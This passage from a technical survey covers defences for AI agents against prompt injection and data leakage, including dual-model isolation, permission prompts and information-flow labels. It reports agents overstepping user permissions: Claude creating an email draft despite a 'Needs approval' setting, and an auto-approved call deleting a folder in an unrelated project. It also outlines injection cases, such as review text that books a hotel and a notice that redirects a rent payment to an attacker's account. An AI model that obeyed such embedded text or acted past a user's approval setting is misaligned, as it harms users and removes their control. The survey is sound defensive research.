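| Fixed plan, and one model compares both replies | Cannot prevent the call, but may spoil the answer | May succeed | Succeeds |
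| Fixed plan, numeric replies, comparison in code | Affects only QuickRide's result | Fails | Succeeds |
| Fixed plan, a separate quarantined call for each reply | Affects only QuickRide's result | Fails | Succeeds |

The third and fourth rows assume that the plan continues when one app fails.

### Leaks around the quarantine

CaMeL's guarantee depends on keeping untrusted text from reaching the privileged model by any route. Ji and colleagues found that such text could get through in error messages. In their test, the agent had to book a restaurant according to its rating. The privileged model's code tried to convert a review into a number without using the quarantined model. The conversion failed, and the error message quoted the review, which contained an instruction to book a hotel. CaMeL returned the message to the privileged model so that it could correct its code, and the corrected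 code booked the hotel. An interpreter can close this route by reporting only the error's type and line number.

In another of their tests, the user asked CaMeL to adjust a rent payment according to a landlord's notice. The notice contained hostile text that led the quarantined model to return the attacker's account number as the landlord's, and the agent scheduled the payment to that account. This is the same problem as with Bob's address, and CaMeL's policies are meant to catch it. But Ji and colleagues had switched off every part of CaMeL that needs manual configuration, including the policies, so the result shows that the plan alone does little to protect the data, not that the policies fail.

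*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) supports this with machine-checked proofs. In its example, a quarantined model drafts a reply to an email and can also read the user's private notes. A hostile email can make the model quote the notes in the reply, and without tags the agent sends it. Tags let the interpreter block the reply, and the proof of this holds for any behaviour of the quarantined model.

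The proof holds only if an attacker cannot see a refused request together with its arguments, since the refusal itself can otherwise reveal the notes. Showing only which tool the system refused is safe. A broker should therefore not return the contents of a blocked message to any app, even for debugging.

All of these designs trust the user's request, but users sometimes paste in text from elsewhere. If a user pastes in a web page, malicious instructions in it can shape the plan that the privileged model writes. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists this trust in the user's request among CaMeL's gaps.

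### Tasks that a fixed plan cannot handle

A fixed plan can handle uncertainty that the planner foresaw. It can book whichever ride is cheaper, or try a second restaurant if the first is full. It fails when the steps themselves depend on what the text says. If a user asks the agent to do whatever a manager's latest email requests, the planner cannot write the steps without reading the email, and reading it would end the isolation. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) identifies such tasks as ones the dual-model pattern cannot solve.

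The same difficulty arises in software repair, even with no attacker involved. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* points out that each patch changes what the next failure looks like, so nobody can write the whole plan at the start.

The loss also shows up on everyday tasks. In Ji and colleagues' tests without attacks, an unprotected GPT-4o agent completed about 80% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with about 60% for CaMeL. They attribute much of the gap to CaMeL's inability to change its plan in response to what it finds. They left ACE out of this comparison because it handles only one query at a time.

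### Attempts to recover flexibility

Several designs from 2025 and 2026 return some information to the planner or allow some changes to the plan. Two of them, FIDES and PFI, build on the dual-model pattern and, according to Ji and colleagues, give the privileged model limited access to untrusted data, subject to either type restrictions or the user's approval. Type restrictions keep the guarantee nearly intact. If the planner learns only whether a manager's email requests a file, a meeting or a payment, the email can affect which of three plans the planner chooses but cannot add another.

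IPIGuard has the agent graph the tool calls it expects to make. During execution, the agent may add calls that only retrieve information, but none that change anything. This would let it look up a missing address halfway through a task. However, a lookup can also send data out, so a broker using this rule would have to check where each added lookup goes and what it contains.

*PlanGuard* (2026) goes further and lets the agent depart from the plan. An isolated planner derives the expected actions from the user's instruction alone. If the agent attempts something else, a second stage blocks the action only if it detects malicious intent. Only the first stage is deterministic, although the paper describes the whole defence that way. Hostile text cannot alter the expected actions, but it may be able to make a harmful action look innocent.

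There is some evidence that attackers can exploit such judgements. Ji and colleagues tested Task Shield and MELON, two defences that use additional model calls to check an agent's actions. They wrote hostile text with separate instructions for the checking model and the agent. The attack success rate rose from about 2% to 5% against Task Shield and from about 1% to 4.5% against MELON. These rates are still low, but the researchers had done little to refine the text. Willison objects to such defences because an attacker will look for the few attempts that get through, so even a detector that catches 99% of attacks is inadequate.

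*AgentArmor* (2025) lets the agent plan as it goes and checks the record of its actions. It converts the record into a graph of which data influenced which call, then blocks calls that break its rules. The paper argues that fixed plans do not control how data moves between steps and cannot serve a user who wants the agent to follow instructions in a tool's output. AgentArmor's approach is more flexible, but its protection depends on the rules and on an accurate description of what each tool does.

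A broker can use different methods for different tasks. Comparing fares, attaching a named file and booking a ride all fit a fixed plan, and the user loses little by it. When a task depends on what a text says, the broker can stop and have a model without tools write the next step in a typed format, such as "send file_17 to the manager". The broker can then show that step to the user and, if the user agrees, plan it as a new request. The text still influences what happens next, but only through a proposal the user has approved.

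## Asking the user for permission

IsolateGPT and CaMeL both ask the user to make the decisions that a program cannot. This protects the user only if the permission prompt describes what will happen and the user reads it.

### What an approval covers

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) defines exactly what an approval authorises. It protects an agent's long-term memory, not messages between apps, but its confirmation gate serves much the same purpose as a broker's consent prompt. Stored text that came from web pages, files or tools can reach the agent's main model or a sensitive tool only after someone confirms it at the gate. The gate displays the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction.

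Jiang and colleagues prove two properties of this design, and they checked the core of the proofs in Lean 4, software that verifies mathematical proofs. The first is that every value passed to a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or something the user confirmed for that tool, byte for byte. The second compares two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂, with the same starting point, user input and random choices but different untrusted text in memory. DT(ρ) stands for everything the gate displayed and the answers it received, and Beh(ρ) for everything the agent did:

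DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) ⟹ Beh(ρ₁) = Beh(ρ₂)

Hidden text therefore cannot influence the agent without changing something that appears at the gate.

The guarantee depends on the prompt displaying the request accurately and on the approval covering exactly the bytes displayed. If a prompt cuts off a long address or shows a model's summary of a message, the user approves something different from what the tool receives.

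A PerMIT approval is also broader than a user might expect. It authorises one value for one tool, and the agent can reuse it indefinitely, whatever the task, the purpose, the value's position in the call or the other values sent with it. Suppose the user confirms John Doe's address for the email tool so that the agent can send him annual_report.pdf. In a later task, the agent could send him tax_return.pdf without a prompt if the user had also typed or confirmed that file name for the email tool, even though the user had never seen the two values together. Similarly, if the user confirmed an account number as the account to pay from, the agent could use it as the account to pay.

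Jiang and colleagues state these limits and leave attacks that combine approved items to future work. A broker between apps that do not trust each other should bind each approval to the current task and to the whole message, including both apps, the function and every field.

### What the prompt has to show

A user judging an exchange needs to know which app is asking, which app will answer, what will pass between them, why, and what will happen as a result. For the annual report, the prompt might look like this:

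```
Email app wants a file from Drive app

File        annual_report.pdf, 2.1 MB, in Finance/2025   [open]
You asked   "Email John Doe and attach annual_report.pdf"
Result      Email app receives a copy. It cannot return the copy.
            No email goes out yet.
Covers      this file, for this task
```

The broker should fill in these lines from its own records. IsolateGPT hides the apps' identities from each other, but the user needs to see them. The purpose should be in the user's own words, because an app can give a plausible but false reason for requesting a file. The broker should show any free text from an app as a quotation, since its author may have written it to persuade the user.

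A permission prompt can easily show the exact content to be shared when it is short, such as a fare or an address. A forty-page report is too long to read in a prompt, so the broker can link to the file and tie the approval to a cryptographic hash of its contents. A different file with the same name would then need a new approval.

The consequences of uninformative permission prompts are hard to show. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, 158 of which describe confirmed harm. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the 290. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

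In another of their examples, a user asked OpenAI's Codex to replace one word in a file. The permission prompt showed a dense shell script and included an option to allow `sed -i`, a command that edits files in place, without further prompts. A user who wanted only one word changed could easily have chosen that option and permitted many other edits.

Apps that use a broker request declared functions, such as "fetch a file", instead of arbitrary commands. The broker can therefore reuse one plain description of each function's effect, written when someone reviews the app. The description is only as reliable as that review, since an app may do more than it declares.

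### How long an answer lasts

IsolateGPT offers three levels of permission. One-time permission covers a single request, session permission lasts until the session ends, and permanent permission carries over to later sessions. IsolateGPT does not allow permanent permission for irreversible actions such as sending an email.

The rule about irreversible actions should also cover disclosure. A deleted file may be recoverable if the drive keeps a copy, but a disclosure can't be undone once an app's developer has read the file. A broker that treats every "read" as harmless would offer permanent permission for disclosures that can't be reversed.

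Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 designs that let users set permissions for agents in *How Agents Ask for Permission*. One of the designs is IsolateGPT, which Roesner helped design. They found that IsolateGPT stores each decision as a rule and applies it to later queries without using a model. This makes its behaviour predictable. But users can change stored permissions only between sessions, so a mistake made early in a long session stays in force until the session ends.

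An implementer should let users revoke a stored permission at any time. If a request does not match the hub's plan, the system should also prompt the user even when a stored permission covers the request, because the hub's warning appears in that prompt.

### Counting the prompts

Each exchange in IsolateGPT has three consent points, so a task with k exchanges produces 3k prompts under one-time permission. Session permission reduces the number of prompts only when exchanges repeat. If it covers later requests for the same function between the same two apps, the user sees 3d prompts, where d is the number of different combinations of requesting app, answering app and function.

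| Exchanges in the task | One-time permission | Session permission, same apps and function | Session permission, different combination each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| 5 | 15 | 3 | 15 |

The email example adds two prompts, one for the initial data and one for sending, which brings the one-time totals to 5, 11 and 17. If the user repeats the task in the same session, session permission removes all the prompts for the exchanges themselves.

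Session permission saves the user the most prompts when one app requests several files from another, but it also hides more of the requests. If the email app requests five files to collect invoices, the user sees only the first file name, and one of the other four requests could be for tax_return.pdf.

A broker with a fixed plan can avoid this trade-off when the user's request already names the files. It can list all five by name in one prompt instead of fifteen, and bind the approval to that list. This does not work for replies, whose content nobody knows in advance, or for files the agent has not found yet.

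### How people answer

Android originally asked for permissions when the user installed an app, but phones later mostly switched to asking when an app needs a particular resource. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) cites a study of the early system, *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012), as evidence that people may overlook or misunderstand permissions.

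Yan tested how people supervise an agent. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, each watched a simulated agent handle a day of email, travel and errands. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or denied every action. In the second group, a model approved some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

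| | Asked about every action | Model referred some actions | User set rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including setup | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approval rate when asked about an unrequested action | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Even participants who saw a plain description of every action approved 40% of the unrequested ones. Many people might welcome some of these, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 participants in this group allowed. Excluding that call, the group still approved 32% of unrequested actions, and 12 of the 34 let the agent read private messages that the task did not require.

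The participants took about eight seconds to make each decision. At that pace, a user would need two minutes to answer the 15 prompts for five exchanges in IsolateGPT. It could take longer if the user opened each file, or much less time if the user stopped reading the prompts.

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 205 people in the US scenarios in which an assistant would pass personal data to tools. Participants could choose to share always, share once, refuse once or never share. In a quarter of the permission questions, the researchers included data that the task did not need.

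Participants shared too much more often than too little, and only 3% never over-shared. They shared unneeded data about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed it was necessary, and still shared it about 38% of the time when they correctly judged it unnecessary. They were more careful with sensitive data, and withheld social security numbers in about 46% of cases where the task needed them.

Both studies used invented situations in which participants risked nothing, so people may be more careful with their own money and messages. But the participants knew that the permission decisions were the task, and Wu, Yang and colleagues warned theirs that tools might collect unnecessary data. Participants in both studies therefore had more reason to concentrate on the prompts than someone trying to send an email.

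### Approval fatigue

People who answer many prompts may start approving them without reading them, which researchers call approval fatigue or consent fatigue. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) asked 16 people about this before testing a permission system. Only three reported reading prompts carefully, while 13 reported using "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away. The 13 may include people who do so only sometimes, which was one of the possible answers.

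These are self-reports from a small group recruited through university mailing lists and LinkedIn. In the test itself, the same people chose "Always Allow" for only 13.3% of decisions in a conventional interface. But they may have been more careful than usual because one of the researchers was moderating over a video call.

User review was a factor in 105 of the 290 incident reports that Zhong and colleagues analysed. In 80 of those 105, the agent's actions were approved automatically, for example because the user had turned prompts off. Some users accept that risk to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. The reports can't be used to estimate how often automatic approval causes harm, because people rarely post public reports about sessions where nothing went wrong.

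In Yan's study, participants who set rules saw fewer prompts than those who reviewed every action, but approved a larger share of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Fatigue does not explain this result. Fewer prompts may be necessary for people to pay attention, but they do not ensure that people refuse what they should.

### Permission from the user's own action

A system can ask for permission less often by treating explicit actions the user already takes as permission. Roesner, Kohno and colleagues proposed this for operating systems in *User-Driven Access Control* (2012). For example, when a user uses a system window to pick a file to attach, that choice can authorise access to that file only.

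Granting permission through the user's own action adds no prompt, and the action identifies the exact object. It also prevents an app from obtaining the permission by giving a misleading reason. However, an agent's user performs few such actions.

The user's request still provides some evidence of what they intend. PerMIT lets values that the user typed go to sensitive tools without confirmation. In the attachment task, this rule would cover the file name, which the user typed, but not an address for John Doe that the agent found in an old email. The user would see only one prompt before the agent sends the email, showing the address, the file and the message body.

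For a request such as "attach the latest report", the broker can display a list of files with its best guess at the top. The user's click confirms or corrects the guess and gives permission. The broker must draw this list itself, because an app that controlled the display could label one file as another.

The method fails when the user is absent or has pasted someone else's text into the request. It also becomes unsafe if a model infers permission from the user's words. For example, a model might interpret "Sort out my taxes" as permission to access every financial document in the drive. A broker that accepted this inference would no longer be relying on a specific user action.

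### Standing policies

A policy set in advance can be more reliable than a permission prompt because the user decides before any hostile text arrives. A program can then apply the policy the same way every time, including when the user is tired or asleep.

Yan's participants made few decisions in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left the decisions to prompts. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule. Every attempt to read private information in the simulation was unrequested, so choosing "never" would have blocked all of them without hindering the task. Only 10 of 35 participants chose it, although participants could not have known when they set the rule that every attempt would be unrequested.

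The rules group's lower blocking rate should be interpreted with some caution. After correction for multiple comparisons, it still differed significantly from the rate in the group that reviewed every action, but not from the rate in the group with a model. Yan also recruited more people for the rules group alone after the first round, though the first-round participants showed a similar pattern.

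The categories may have been too broad. "Never spend money" would block the airport ride the user requested, while "allow" would also permit the lounge pass. ConLeash, the system that Li, Khabra and colleagues tested, addresses this by offering narrower permissions at the moment of the request. It describes each call as a boundary:

φ = ⟨lᵢ, lₒ, τ, E⟩

Here lᵢ is where the data comes from, lₒ is where it goes, τ is how sensitive it is, and E is what the call can do, such as read or write. A call φ passes without a prompt if φ ⊑ φ′ for some boundary φ′ that the user has approved, meaning that φ is no broader than φ′ in any of the four parts. For example, a user who has approved searches in `/project/sales/` gets a new prompt if the agent tries to search `/home/`. Users can also approve specific files, folders or recipients, and can state absolute limits such as "never send files outside /project/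 to external recipients".

Each of the 16 participants completed three tasks with ConLeash and three with an interface that offered "Allow", "Deny" and "Always Allow" for a whole tool. They chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3% with the other interface. With ConLeash, existing permissions covered 41.9% of calls, so those calls needed no prompt. Fifteen participants preferred ConLeash, and the other had no preference. These results suggest that people are willing to decide in advance when the permission is narrow enough, though the study was small and Li, Khabra and colleagues were evaluating their own system.

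Any such policy also depends on a correct description of each action. Yan built a model-based classifier that categorizes tools using their names, descriptions and input formats. A simulated "never" rule based on its labels failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked. Referring uncertain cases to the user reduced this to 11%. Yan did not test deliberately misleading descriptions, an obvious tactic for a hostile developer. ConLeash also uses a model to classify calls, and its threat model excludes malicious servers.

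A broker for apps that do not trust each other should therefore take each function's category from an independent review. It could then offer ConLeash-style options, such as "files in Finance/2025, to John Doe, until Friday". The broker would need to add the time limit itself, because ConLeash's policy language cannot express time limits.

### Predicted decisions

A broker could also learn from a user's earlier answers. Wu, Yang and colleagues built a predictor that combines two models. One is a language model that reads the user's past decisions along with information such as age and attitude to privacy. The other looks for people who have answered similar questions the same way as the user and passes on its most confident recommendations.

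They tested it on 7,563 answers in which participants had chosen "always share" or "never share", and it predicted 85.1% correctly. It would have allowed 15.2% of the requests that users had refused. Accuracy rose to 94.4% for high-confidence predictions, but these covered only 25.9% of requests, so the user would still have to answer the rest.

Participants had chosen to share in 69% of these cases, so a baseline that always predicted "share" would have been right 69% of the time. The predictor was only 66.9% accurate without any history from the user, but 77.7% accurate with one to four earlier queries, so most of its value came from learning about the individual. It was perfect for 12.7% of participants, but right only 49% of the time for one person whose willingness to share differed sharply from one subject to another.

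Predicting the user's answer suits frequent, low-risk choices, such as whether a film app may see the user's favourite films. Prediction can also adapt to new kinds of data that no rule covers. However, because it tries to match what the user would choose, it may over-share for someone who habitually does so. It also cannot guarantee that a particular piece of data stays private. A broker could use predictions to preselect an answer or suggest a rule, but require the user to decide explicitly about financial, medical and identity data.

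In PerMIT, once enough users have confirmed the same stored item for the same tool, others can use it with that tool without another check. In a simulated community of 120 users, this saved each user an average of 2.36 approvals, or 38%. It could help with shared facts, such as a company's support address. But other people's approvals give the broker no evidence of whether this user wants John Doe to have a tax return.

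### A model that approves on the user's behalf

A model can judge whether an action seems safe or fits the task, instead of predicting the user's preferences. It does not get tired, and it can consider details that a general rule leaves out. In Yan's experiment, the model allowed eight actions and referred ten to the participant, including all seven unrequested ones. These participants saw 44% fewer prompts than those who reviewed every action, and blocked only slightly fewer unrequested actions.

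The test conditions were favourable to the model, because Yan generated its decisions before the study and none of the actions involved an attacker trying to influence it. In this group, unrequested actions went ahead only when a participant approved them. The result supports using a model to decide which questions to ask users, but does not show that a model can safely answer those questions in their place.

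Li, Khabra and colleagues replayed 50 real work sessions through the auto mode of Claude Code, in which a model decides whether an action may proceed. Auto mode approved 1,428 of 1,435 calls. By the researchers' definition, 291 of the calls exceeded what the user had previously authorised. Auto mode stopped six of these, and ConLeash caught 278. One approved call deleted a folder in a project other than the one the agent had been working on.

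The comparison favours ConLeash because it measures what ConLeash was built to detect. Auto mode is designed to detect actions that are dangerous in themselves, and Li, Khabra and colleagues describe the two systems as complementary. But the result shows that a model can classify an action as harmless even when it exceeds the user's permission.

A model can also make the decisions at PerMIT's gate. When Jiang and colleagues used models as verifiers on a benchmark of poisoned memories, no attacks succeeded. With a gate that accepted everything, between 0 and 10% succeeded, depending on the agent's model. The rest of the design therefore stopped most attacks, so the benchmark could show only a small benefit from the verifiers. The verifiers' mistakes also made the agent less useful. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, the benchmark's main usefulness score was 96 with perfect decisions at the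 gate, 90 when the same model was the verifier and 77 to 80 with two small models. Jiang and colleagues did not test attackers who could refine their text against these verifiers.

If a model approves requests for the user and reads the apps' text, that text can manipulate it just as it can manipulate the agent it supervises. A broker can reduce this risk by showing the model only the user's request and the typed fields of the message. Even then, the model's approval should not override a user's "never", and the user should be able to see which decisions the model made.

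### Acting first and asking later

Some actions do not need permission in advance if the user can undo them. YoloFS, a file system built by Zhong and colleagues, holds all of an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. The agent works without interruption, and the user reviews the changes at the end instead of guessing what each command will do.

The agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive effects. In the other three, the changes stayed in the separate area, where the user could still reject them. In 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as with the usual prompts and needed less user input.

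YoloFS still asks before certain reads, because a user cannot undo the leak of a secret. A broker can also treat reversible actions differently, letting apps draft an email, add a provisional calendar entry or edit a copy of a document, and then asking the user once about the result. Yan suggests a short countdown for reversible actions, during which the user can cancel. A broker could similarly hold outgoing messages for a minute, but it cannot take back data that one app has already received from another.

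### What researchers propose and what companies offer

Michael and Roesner identify three aims in the 21 designs they reviewed. Twelve designs try to reduce the user's effort, 11 base their rules on a formal method, and 12 enforce decisions deterministically, meaning the same request under the same rules always gets the same result. No design fully achieves all three. Only six clearly let users change or revoke permissions later.

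These aims conflict. Permissions written in ordinary language or predicted by a model are easy for the user, but a model usually has to turn them into rules and may misread them. ConLeash has this weakness even though its rules are deterministic once they exist. It correctly enforced 45 of the 48 limits its participants wrote, but could not interpret vague ones such as "don't touch my photos". A broker can reduce the risk of misreading by showing the user the resulting rule with a few examples of what it would allow and block.

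Michael and Roesner also tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026: Claude, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT, ChatGPT's agent mode and Codex. They used new accounts, granted a few permissions, gave the agents tasks and then tried to revoke access. Four of the five relied on frequent permission prompts at least some of the time. The exception was ChatGPT's agent mode, which offered no way to set permissions for its remote browser.

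The other agents gave users different amounts of control. ChatGPT required approval for every action that had a permission setting, and the researchers found no way to approve any of them in advance. Codex offered automatic review by a model, which was off by default and could only be turned on for every tool in a session at once. In Claude Cowork, users could not withdraw a session's access to a folder, and the session still had that access if they reopened it later.

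Claude let users set individual actions to "Needs approval". With this setting on, it created an email draft without asking, and explained that it had inferred permission from the user's request. The researchers reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic. The setting was supposed to leave the decision to the user, and the only stricter option was to block the action entirely. A draft does little harm, and many users would be glad to avoid the prompt, but a broker that infers consent in this way should make this a separate setting that the user can turn off.

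## Limiting what happens to data after delivery

A consent prompt covers one exchange between two apps. The receiving app can then pass the data on in another exchange, which the user may have allowed for a different reason.

Suppose a user has a medical-appointment app, a calendar app and a travel app. The user lets the appointment app add entries to the calendar, and lets the calendar app share the user's commitments with the travel app so that trips don't clash with them. The user would refuse to let the appointment app send anything to the travel app. The appointment app adds "Cardiology follow-up, 14 May" to the calendar. Later, the travel app requests the commitments for May, and the calendar app returns that entry with its title. The user permitted both exchanges, yet the travel app now has medical information that the user wanted to keep from it.

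None of the apps broke a rule. A user who read Friday's reply might notice the title, but with a standing permission the user would not be prompted. Data can travel along any chain of permitted exchanges, so the user would have to trace every path from the app that holds an item to know where it may end up.

### Permission re-delegation on Android

Felt, Wang and colleagues (2011), in *Permission Re-Delegation*, studied a related problem on phones, where an app that has a permission can carry out a privileged action for an app that lacks it. This is a form of the confused deputy problem. They found 15 such vulnerabilities in five of Android's core system apps. They proposed a defence called IPC Inspection. When one app sends another a message, the operating system reduces the receiver's permissions to those the sender also has. *Towards Taming Privilege-Escalation Attacks on Android* describes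 a monitor that checks the whole chain of calls behind a request and also covers apps that collude.

Checks like these could stop the travel app from using the calendar app to query the appointment app. They would not stop Friday's exchange, because the calendar app made its own copy of the data on Monday and can read it without permission. To prevent that exchange, the restriction has to keep applying to the data after it is copied.

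### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control gives each piece of data a label and passes the label on to anything derived from it. With two categories, medical and financial, there are four possible labels:

```
        {medical, financial}
           /           \
     {medical}      {financial}
           \           /
               { }
```

Here c₁ ⊑ c₂ means that c₂ includes every category in c₁. Data labelled c₁ may flow to a place labelled c₂ only if c₁ ⊑ c₂. An app's label is its clearance, which sets the most sensitive data it may receive. So data labelled {medical} may go to an app with the clearance {medical} or {medical, financial}, but not to one with {financial} or { }.

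When a program combines data labelled c₁ and c₂, the result gets their join, c₁ ⊔ c₂, which is the lowest label above both. In this example, the join contains all the categories from either label, so a note about a prescription and its price gets {medical, financial}. The meet, c₁ ⊓ c₂, is the highest label below both, and it is the upper limit on the label of data that must go to two places. A set of labels in which every pair has a join and a meet is a lattice.

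Labels can also record trustworthiness. In that case trusted ⊑ untrusted, and combining trusted data with untrusted data gives an untrusted result.

### Checking a plan before it runs

ACE, the design by Li and colleagues that fixes the plan before any app runs, can check a plan's data flows in advance. One of their examples loads a user's bank details and emails them:

```
data = load_bank_details()
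send_email(content=data)
```

The first app has the clearance {financial} and the second has {personal}. The check goes through the program line by line:

1. ACE gives an app's output the same label as the app, so `data` gets {financial}.
2. The call to `send_email` requires {financial} ⊑ {personal}.
3. The set {personal} does not include the financial category, so ACE rejects the plan before either app runs.

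ACE then checks the other combinations of installed apps that could carry out the plan. If none passes, it stops with an error. The user also labels the query, and ACE adds that label to every flow because the query shaped the plan.

Loops and branches need more care. If a loop sends the variable `a` over the network and then loads the bank details into `a`, the first pass sends nothing sensitive but the second sends the details. ACE therefore repeats its analysis of a loop until the labels stop changing. A branch can leak data without copying it, for example by setting a public variable to 0 or 1 depending on the first character of a secret. ACE catches this kind of leak, called an implicit flow, by adding the condition's label to everything inside the branch.

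In the calendar example, the calendar app needs the clearance {medical} to receive Monday's entry. ACE has no access to how an app produced its output, so it labels everything the calendar app returns as {medical}. A travel app with the clearance { } therefore receives nothing from the calendar app. This protection works even though the copying took place in an earlier task, but it also blocks the information that the user is free on 15 May.

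No choice of clearances would give the user exactly what they wanted. If the three apps have clearances a, b and c, the two permitted exchanges require a ⊑ b and b ⊑ c, which imply a ⊑ c. The broker must block the calendar's replies, label individual entries, or make an exception for some of the data.

### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft planner that checks data labels while the agent runs. Each label records whether the data is trustworthy and who may read it. Labels apply to messages, tool calls, arguments and results, and can also apply to a single field in a result.

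Combining two items keeps only the people who may read both. For example, if Maria and John may read an email but only Maria may read a budget file, then only Maria may read a summary of the two. FIDES has two basic rules:

- The agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the call and its arguments have trusted labels.
- The agent may send data only if everyone who will receive it is allowed to read it.

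The second rule alone does not stop prompt injection. A hostile email could still cause the agent to send a message, but only to people already allowed to read that message's contents. Developers can also adjust the rules for each argument. For example, they can require a trusted recipient, as in CaMeL, but allow untrusted text in the message.

Like other dual-model designs, FIDES hides results in variables, but it does so only when showing a result to the planner would make its context's label more restrictive.

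Developers set the labels with small programs wrapped around each tool. FIDES treats the user's message as trusted and public by default. The user does not set the policy, which Michael and Roesner describe as fixed at the architectural level. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) presents Prudentia, an extension of FIDES that lets the user override a blocked action.

In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks on a basic agent without policy checks and none on FIDES with the checks on. They had labelled every field that the benchmark's attacks target as untrusted, so the result shows that the enforcement works when the labels are right. A developer who doesn't know where an attack will come from may choose worse labels.

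### GAAP

*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) presents GAAP, which labels individual items such as a passport number or the contents of one file. GAAP keeps the user's personal details in a private database under names like "date of birth", and the user writes requests with these names instead of the values. When the agent's plan uses an item, GAAP's interpreter looks up the value and labels it with the item's name.

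Suppose the user asks the agent to check in for a flight. Before the agent sends the passport number to the airline, GAAP looks for a stored decision about sharing that number with that airline. If it finds none, it prompts the user for a decision and stores the answer, unless the user allows the disclosure just once. It also prompts the user to supply or confirm any value missing from the private database.

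GAAP keeps a log of disclosures across tasks, so it has a record that the airline received the user's passport number. If the user later asks the agent to email the airline's check-in confirmation to a friend, the confirmation might contain that number. GAAP therefore applies the passport label to the confirmation and checks whether the friend is allowed to receive the passport number.

The same method handles the calendar example. On Monday, GAAP logs that the calendar app received the appointment. On Friday, it uses that log entry to label the calendar's reply and checks for permission to share the appointment with the travel app. The user can refuse this permission.

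By default, GAAP assumes that a service may return anything it has ever received. Annotations make the labels more precise by listing who receives the data in each call and which inputs the service may return. For example, an annotation can specify that a food-ordering service may return the list of dishes but not the password. Annotations can also narrow what might otherwise be a request to share all the user's files with everyone reachable by email to a request about one file and one address. Stanley and colleagues expect a public community to write and review the annotations, because a service's owner may be untrustworthy.

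GAAP's developers tried seven attacks on each of 20 tasks they had assembled, and none leaked data. In a separate run of 100 tasks, 80 of them variations on the original 20, GAAP averaged 1.5 requests to the user per task, compared with 3.8 when it did not store permissions.

| | ACE | FIDES | GAAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it labels | Queries, apps and variables in the plan | Messages, calls, arguments and results | Named items and results of calls |
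| Who sets the labels | The user, along with registered app clearances | Developers | The system, from item names and reviewed annotations |
| What it asks the user | To label queries and data sources | Nothing during a task | For missing values, and whether a recipient may have an item |
| What its designers claim | No plan runs if its flows break the label rules | Explicit secrecy, defined below | No disclosure through the system without the user's permission |

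GAAP is claimed to keep data confidential even if the model and services are hostile, but an attacker could still make the agent take a harmful action that discloses no data. It also does not protect private values that the user types into the request. Michael and Roesner found no proof of correct enforcement in any of the 21 systems they surveyed, though they thought GAAP might come closest.

### Noninterference

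The strongest standard for confidentiality is noninterference. It means that changing secret data never changes anything an outsider can observe. To state it precisely, let d₁ and d₂ be two versions of the stored data, and write d₁ =ₗ d₂ if their public parts are identical. Let Obs(d) be everything an outsider can observe when the system starts with d. The system satisfies noninterference if, for every d₁ and d₂:

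d₁ =ₗ d₂ ⟹ Obs(d₁) = Obs(d₂)

Suppose an agent reads a medical file and calls a hotel's step-free booking function only if the file mentions a knee operation. The hotel learns something about the file from receiving the call, even if the call contains no text from the file. The hotel would observe different behavior for two files that differ only in whether they mention the operation, so the agent violates noninterference.

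Costa and colleagues aim for a weaker property called explicit secrecy. Let g be the combined effect on the stored data of the calls that the agent made in one run, starting from d₁. Explicit secrecy requires that, for every d₂ with d₁ =ₗ d₂:

g(d₁) =ₗ g(d₂)

This applies the same calls to both versions of the data, so it rules out copying a secret to a public place. It does not cover what an outsider can infer from the agent's choice of calls, such as the hotel booking. Costa and colleagues show that their label tracking can enforce this property if the model always gives the same output for the same input. They consider noninterference too restrictive because, once an agent had called a tool that might read something secret, it essentially could no longer call any tool that might write something public.

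ACE and GAAP can detect the hotel case because they also apply a condition's label to the calls that depend on it. This brings them closer to noninterference, but their protection still depends on the labels and the channels they can observe.

### Missing and wrong labels

ACE cannot detect a leak from a source that the user forgot to label. A wrong label can be just as harmful. If GAAP stored a social security number under "date of birth", it would check the wrong permission before sharing the number. The user therefore has to confirm each name and value.

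Whoever independently reviews each app's functions should also label its data. If developers labeled their own data, the appointment app's developer might mark entries as non-medical to make them easier to share.

*APPA* (2026) describes how to handle tools that are not fully labelled. Its checks are cautious enough that any call that passes with partial labels would also pass with complete ones. A missing label may block a useful action, but it does not permit a forbidden one. This guarantee does not cover tools that behave differently from their descriptions.

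### Deliberate release

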